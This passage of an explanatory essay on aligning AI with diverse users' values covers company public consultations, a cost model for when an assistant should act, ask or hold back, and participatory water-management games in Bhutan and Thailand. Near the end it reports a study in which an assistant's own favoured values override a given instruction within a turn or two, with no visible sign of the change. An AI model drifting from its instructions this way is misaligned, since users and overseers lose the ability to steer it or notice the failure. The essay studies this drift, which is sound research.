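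GPT-4 also wrote the stories to make each change of values look like a plausible gain in wisdom, so participants may have agreed because the stories were persuasive. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge this risk. They hadn't yet trained a model on the graph, and they don't know whether the method would work in countries with very different cultures, such as Nigeria or China.

### When companies ask the public

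AI companies have tried simpler procedures. In 2023, Anthropic asked about 1,000 American adults to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) describes how the researchers went further than a survey by turning the results into a "constitution", a written list of principles, and training a language model to follow it. But Klingefjord and colleagues complain that statements with broad support tended to be vague, such as "The AI should always do the right thing". People in communities A, B and C could all vote for that statement and still disagree about the pupil.

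Asking people for their reasons may help. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, point out that a ranking records what people prefer but not why. B's parents might score P1 at 0 because they think sex before marriage is wrong, or because they believe confidential advice leads to more teenage pregnancies. *Beyond Preferences* (2026) reports a method that builds a constitution from people's stated reasons and values. Survey participants overwhelmingly preferred this constitution to one from an earlier method.

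OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a more international exercise, in which about 1,000 people in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States, ranked four possible answers to each of several sensitive questions. A language model ranked the same answers according to the company's Model Spec, and people agreed with it about 80% of the time. They disagreed with it most over political content, sexual content and criticism of conspiracy theories. But OpenAI acknowledges that the ranking model had already been trained on human preference data, so some of the agreement may come from that training instead of the Model Spec.

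The participants also wrote and rated criteria for a good answer to each question. In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) published about 15,000 of these criteria for 986 questions, along with a shorter version that keeps up to four compatible, highly rated criteria per question. One question asked about the economic advantages of polygyny (having several wives) in rural Senegal. Some participants wanted the answer to stay on economics and avoid moral or religious comment. Others wanted it to explain the Islamic context or point out men's power over women. The short version includes criteria for a neutral tone, cited economic advantages, simple analogies and a mention of gender equality, but none for the Islamic context.

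Hitzig and colleagues say that the short version often reflects their participants' dominant views. The participants all had to read English, so few if any are likely to have come from the Senegalese villages in question.

They also tested the criteria on new answers with 982 people. The criteria matched the crowd's combined ranking on about 75% of comparisons, but an individual's preference only a little over 60% of the time. Part of the gap is unavoidable, because no single set of criteria can match people who disagree. A company can therefore follow public opinion accurately and still disappoint a large minority on each question.

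Participants in the largest exercises are asked for less. Anthropic (2026) surveyed nearly 52,000 Americans and found that 48% put curing diseases among their top three hopes for AI, while 64% feared that people would lose jobs to it. Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026) describes asking 81,000 users of its chatbot Claude, in 159 countries, what they wanted from AI. Answers like these can guide a company's priorities, but the company can't infer from a hope of curing cancer how its chatbot should answer the 15-year-old.

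In all these exercises, the company decides what to do with the answers. OpenAI adopted some of the changes its participants' answers suggested, postponed others and rejected the rest after internal review. It had a reasonable argument for keeping control, since participants judged single answers and had no reason to consider, for example, whether a permissive rule would allow large-scale political manipulation. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* had many contributors inside and outside the company, but it is the company's own statement of the values it intends Claude to have. Lawfare objects that a handful of employees shape such systems through processes the public can't see. Consultation can improve a company's decisions, but it isn't a fair procedure in Gabriel's sense if the company can ignore the result.

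In *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, Frazier (2026) proposes a council of 100 randomly chosen Americans. They would study AI for three months and then choose three constitutions from those submitted by companies, researchers and petitioners. Certain federal contracts would require companies to train a model on one of the three. Choosing three leaves some room for pluralism, and the contracts are valuable enough that few companies would refuse.

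But the council would represent only Americans, while people all over the world use the same models. A procedure that is fair within the United States could still impose American choices on a user in Senegal. Other countries could set up their own councils, but their majorities might choose rules that oppress minorities. Builders would therefore need to hold every council's choices to the common minimum.

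## Building for users whose values are unknown

In the school chatbot example, parents in all three communities had already scored the policies. Suppose the builder now offers the same chatbot in a fourth community, D, where nobody has asked parents to score them. D's parents may want exactly what the builder already offers, or they may hate it. The builder needs to find out which before looking for a fair way to settle a conflict, since there may not be one.

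### Why values can be unknown

Users' values are often unknown because nobody has asked about them. D's parents may have firm views about what a 15-year-old should hear about contraception, and a few interviews would reveal them.

Users may have no view on whether a chatbot should keep a teenager's secrets, because they have never had to think about it. Asking them can then create an opinion rather than reveal one. Voinov, Seppelt and colleagues (2014), in *Values in socio-environmental modelling*, describe how people may tell a surveyor that they don't use something nature provides, then start noticing it and eventually harvest it.

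People also hide what they value. A parent who disagrees with the head teacher may keep quiet at a school meeting, and a pupil may keep quiet at home. Values change too as people use a model, so parents who opposed the chatbot in September might depend on it by June. Voinov and colleagues complain that modellers usually treat a society's values as fixed, even though people constantly learn and adapt.

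If users' values are unknown because nobody has asked about them, more interviews are a good remedy. Interviews help less if users haven't made up their minds, are afraid to answer, or will think differently in a year.

### Acting, asking or holding back

Suppose that an answer which matches a user's values is worth 10, one that clashes with them costs 20, and giving no answer is worth 0. If the chance of a match is $p$, acting is worth

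$$10p - 20(1-p) = 30p - 20.$$

With $p = 0.6$, acting has an expected value of −2, so the system should hold back. Acting is better than holding back only when $p$, the chance of a match, is above two-thirds. But the system could also ask first, which subtracts 1 for the user's time. If the user answers truthfully and the system then does what they want, asking is worth 10 − 1 = 9. Acting without asking is better than that only if $p$ is above about 97%.

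The figure of 9 is correct only if the system can give either kind of answer. If it can give only one, asking only helps it decide whether to answer, and is worth 0.6 × 10 − 1 = 5.

Holding back can also do harm. Someone with no doctor nearby might be 5 points worse off without an answer. Acting, at −2, would then be better than silence, and the threshold for acting would drop from two-thirds to a half.

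Asking can also waste time if mistakes are easy to correct. If correcting a mismatch reduces the value of the result by 2, acting first has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 8 = 9.2, slightly more than asking. Acting first suits an email that the user will read before sending, but not a message that tells a young woman's parents she is pregnant, because that disclosure can't be undone.

In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) built an assistant that makes these comparisons. It lists several things the user might want, simulates how they would answer a question, and asks only if the likely improvement outweighs the trouble of asking. (*Value of Information* (2026) proposes a similar rule, in which the system keeps asking until no question is worth the trouble.) On household tasks, the assistant satisfied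 56% to 59% of users' preferences. A system trained to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. When users could easily correct its answers, the assistant often determined that asking was not worthwhile. Ordinary reasoning models, by contrast, asked fewer questions the more they reasoned.

The researchers used a language model to simulate the users in these experiments and specified each user's preferences. Simulated users like these always have an answer and no reason to hide it, so the results apply best to values that are unknown only because nobody has asked about them.

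Real answers are less reliable. Suppose there are two possible answers and people give the true one with probability $r$. A system that always follows the answer gets $30r - 21$, which is 6 if $r$ is 0.9 but 0 if $r$ is 0.7. A more careful system would combine the answer with its prior estimate. With $r = 0.7$, it should act if the answer confirms its initial guess, because the chance of a match rises from 60% to 78%, and hold back if the answer contradicts that guess, because such an answer is right only 61% of the time. This makes asking worth 0.8, a little better than never asking.

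Fear produces a worse kind of error because it pushes everyone's answers in the same direction, so asking more parents in the same way wouldn't help. If all of D's parents say what the head teacher wants to hear, their answers contain no information and the chance of a match is still 0.6. A builder that believes them will act, and ends up with −3 after the deduction for asking.

### Asking people and watching them

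Surveys are the cheapest way to ask users what they value, but they don't allow follow-up questions about surprising answers. Interviews do, and AI has made them much cheaper. For Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, a version of Claude interviewed Claude users worldwide, in 70 languages, within a week. Claude asked everyone a fixed list of questions, then adapted its follow-up questions to their answers. Many people began by talking about productivity. When Claude asked what they hoped to gain from it, some who wanted help with email said they wanted more time with their families.

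This is useful to know, since an assistant that filled the saved hours with more work would disappoint them. But a question about someone's deeper hopes invites a more personal answer, so it's hard to tell whether people already held these values or Claude's question prompted them. Everyone in the study had a Claude account and chose to take part, so the study probably missed people who avoid AI because of their values.

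Builders can also watch which suggestions people accept, what they rewrite and when they give up. Behaviour is harder to fake than a survey answer, but harder to interpret. The Indian writers who accepted more of GPT-4o's text than the Americans did may have liked its style or just wanted to finish. A program that learned Rosemary's values from her decisions would infer that she enjoys risk, when she might be following her system every week because she fears for her job.

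### Sharing water in Bhutan

A third approach is to build the model with the people who will use it. In companion modelling, researchers alternate between fieldwork, role-playing games and computer simulations. *Multi-agent systems and role games* calls the model a "companion" because it assists in mediation and changes along with the people involved. One early test used a game to show villagers in Senegal how a model of their irrigation schemes worked.

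In *Companion Modelling for Collective Learning & Action in Water Management*, Barnaud, Promburom and colleagues describe a later case in Lingmuteychu, a Bhutanese valley with seven villages and about 1,200 people. By custom, farmers upstream took as much water as they needed. The upper village, Limbukha, released water to the others only from the tenth day of the fifth lunar month, which was late for planting out their rice. The villages had been taking the dispute to court for years without settling it.

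In 2003, researchers from a government agricultural centre made a board game for farmers from Limbukha and Dompola, a village downstream. Players managed crops, money, labour and cards that stood for water. They played one session talking only to people from their own village and another talking to both villages. In a further session they swapped roles, so the upstream farmers had to wait for water.

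At first the players in the upstream role took all the water they needed, as in real life. Then they found they could share it and still earn as much. The researchers had based the game's farming figures on experiments in real fields, so the players learned something about growing rice as well as about their neighbours. Part of the apparent conflict of values may have been a mistaken belief about how much water the upper village could spare.

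Players told interviewers that the most important thing they learned was what other people's situations were like. But in the discussion after the first game, they talked at length about exchanging labour, and nobody openly raised sharing water. They later agreed on a fairer rule, but farmers in Limbukha refused to follow it because nobody had signed anything.

The researchers returned in May 2005 with a simpler game, about water alone, for all seven villages. This time the players agreed to create a committee to manage the valley's water, and everyone signed. The committee formally began in December. *Learning to Share Water in the Highlands of Bhutan*, an account by CPWF, the international research programme that funded the work, reports that the villages agreed Limbukha would release water five days earlier than custom required. The committee oversaw repairs to an abandoned irrigation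 channel and the building of ponds, and five more villages later joined the process.

This is an impressive result for a board game, but the evaluation was limited. The researchers interviewed players the day after each game and monitored the effects for six months after the second one, but they had no comparison valley where villagers negotiated without a game. The government was also preparing to hand control of water to local people and had already chosen Lingmuteychu as a pilot site, so a committee might have formed anyway. Barnaud and colleagues used similar games at two places in northern Thailand, but nobody there had put the new rules into practice by the time they wrote. They think official support made much of the difference.

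The Thai cases show how easily a builder can mistake silence for agreement. In the village of Mae Salaep, a few well-off farmers had laid the first water pipes, and by custom nobody else could draw water upstream of them. In the discussion nobody criticised this rule, and participants said the problem was a lack of water. A representative of the local government proposed a single large reservoir. Others feared it would benefit only a minority but didn't dare say so. The facilitator waited, asked for other ideas and called a vote, and everyone chose several small weirs that groups of households would share. A researcher who had stopped at the first apparent consensus would have recorded support for the reservoir.

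At the other Thai site, Mae Hae, players agreed that no farmer should plant more than three plots. They broke the rule in a later session, when prices were good. They may have changed their minds, or never valued the rule as much as they said.

### Whose ends participation serves

Gatzweiler, Antonaccio and Rutirasiri (2023) observed a project meant to improve the response to disease outbreaks. In *A Constructive Approach to Participatory Computerised Modelling*, they concluded that participation can mainly serve the modellers. Participants supply data about their behaviour, specialists build the model somewhere else, and the real aim becomes showing what the model can do. Voinov and colleagues give such critics more to worry about, because they want modellers to use lessons from advertising to influence the public's values. Their defence is that modellers have values anyway and should state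 them openly so that others can challenge them, but this is weaker where participants are afraid to challenge anybody.

Gatzweiler and colleagues still support participation. They want the community to define the problem, and they want a group new to modelling to start from a blank sheet instead of the researchers' draft.

By that standard, the work in Bhutan and Thailand has a mixed record. The researchers in Bhutan proposed and designed the game, and used what they learned to build a computer model mainly for academic purposes. But the villages had been fighting over water for generations, so the researchers didn't invent the problem. At both Thai sites, the projects began with questions about land, such as soil erosion. The participants asked to work on water instead, and the researchers built new games about it.

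Participants can also correct the model itself. *Collaborative Modeling and Simulation to Mitigate High-Elevation Rangeland Degradation in Eastern Bhutan* (Gurung, Le Page and Trébuil, 2022) describes a workshop for 12 herders from two communities that had been in open conflict over a pasture for three decades. The herders accepted the simplified game but not the researchers' map of the pasture. An influential man from one community and a woman who led the other redrew the map together, and their version showed worse damage than the researchers' map had.

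The herders then played three sessions. In the last one, they managed the pasture jointly, earned more and damaged the land less, though by then they had also had more practice. A student observer studied the communities for three weeks before the workshop and three weeks after it, which is a better evaluation than most. Gurung and colleagues say that they got the two sides talking, and that nobody could expect a lasting solution from so short an exercise. All three also worked on the irrigation study, so the people judging the method also practise it.

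### Correcting an assistant during use

Users may discover what they value only when an assistant gets it wrong. In *Co-Constructing Alignment*, Arzberger, Liscio and colleagues (2026) asked 12 researchers from engineering, the social sciences and the humanities to keep a diary of moments when a language model's response didn't fit. The participants recorded what they had asked for, what they got, how they responded and how it ended. Two weeks later they joined one of four three-hour workshops, where they discussed which values had been at stake and sketched controls for handling such responses.

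One participant asked in general terms for publications on movements against slavery, and most of the results were about the United States. Another asked how to deal with distress among research participants, and the model suggested that leaving out people in a mental health crisis would be untrue to the study's approach. Participants usually responded by rewording the request or adding examples, and one started a new conversation. Some did nothing, including one who had no interest in learning prompting tricks.

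They rarely mentioned values until something had gone wrong. A questionnaire beforehand might therefore have missed that they valued care for vulnerable people, which the advice about distress went against. They suggested controls such as a map showing where the material in an answer comes from, sliders for trade-offs between values, and a daily limit on use. Several thought that the right response is sometimes not to use the model.

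The study is small, and Arzberger and colleagues recruited the participants through their own academic networks. Many of the diary entries describe plain errors, such as invented sources, that no user would want, whatever their values. Participants also found it hard to identify the value behind a bad answer and to turn that value into a control. Nobody built the controls, so the study is evidence of what some users would like to do, but not of whether it would work. Arzberger and colleagues warn that this approach could make users responsible for repairing a product they didn't build. They recommend keeping it optional and inviting users to take part mainly when the stakes are high.

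They suggest connecting the sliders to methods that steer a model without retraining it. A follow-up by some of the same researchers, *Model vs. User* (Liscio, Arzberger and colleagues, 2026), gives reason for caution. It staged ten-turn conversations between an assistant and a second language model that played the user. The two pushed towards the same value or opposite ones, such as self-direction and security. When only the user pushed, the assistant tended to follow. When the two pushed in opposite directions, the value the assistant's model had favoured from the start won on average in 39 of 48 comparisons.

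The effect of an instruction could also fade quickly. Liscio and colleagues told one model, Qwen3-14B, to favour self-direction while the user pressed for security. Its lean towards self-direction fell from 2.10 standard deviations in the first turn to 0.4 or less from the second turn on. Its text stayed fluent, so a user might not have noticed the change. Directly changing the model's internal activity made the effect last longer, but sometimes made the model repeat itself.

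The models were fairly small, and Liscio and colleagues estimated their values from internal activity without checking the estimates against people's judgements. Larger assistants may keep to an instruction better. Still, builders who offer such a slider should test it over a whole conversation, moving it in both directions.

### Hundreds of millions of users

A few workshops can show a builder which questions to ask everyone else, so it doesn't need to run the 25 million workshops of 12 that would cover 300 million users. A dozen parents and pupils in community D could act out the conversation about contraception, with the parents playing the pupils. If confidentiality turned out to worry them more than the information did, the builder could survey thousands of families about confidentiality.

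An assistant can ask users about their values during a conversation, which works at any scale because users answer only for themselves. The difficulty is asking rarely enough. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) explores training assistants to clarify requests without exceeding the effort each user chooses to spend. An assistant could then ask only when a mismatch in values would do real harm, and guess in other cases.

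Corrections are also easy to collect, but they overrepresent people who complain. If an answer offends 10% of users in both A and D, and A's users are five times as likely to say so, dissatisfaction will look five times as common in A. Some users may hesitate to tell a company what they value. In Anthropic's survey of Americans, only 15% trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used. Local organisations that people trust might get franker answers.

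An assistant can't use questions or corrections during a conversation to learn the values of people who never talk to it. If a landlord asks it which of two tenants to evict, it can ask about the landlord's priorities but can't ask the tenants about theirs. The builder would have to interview tenants or hold workshops with them beforehand, and decide with them what the assistant should refuse to do.
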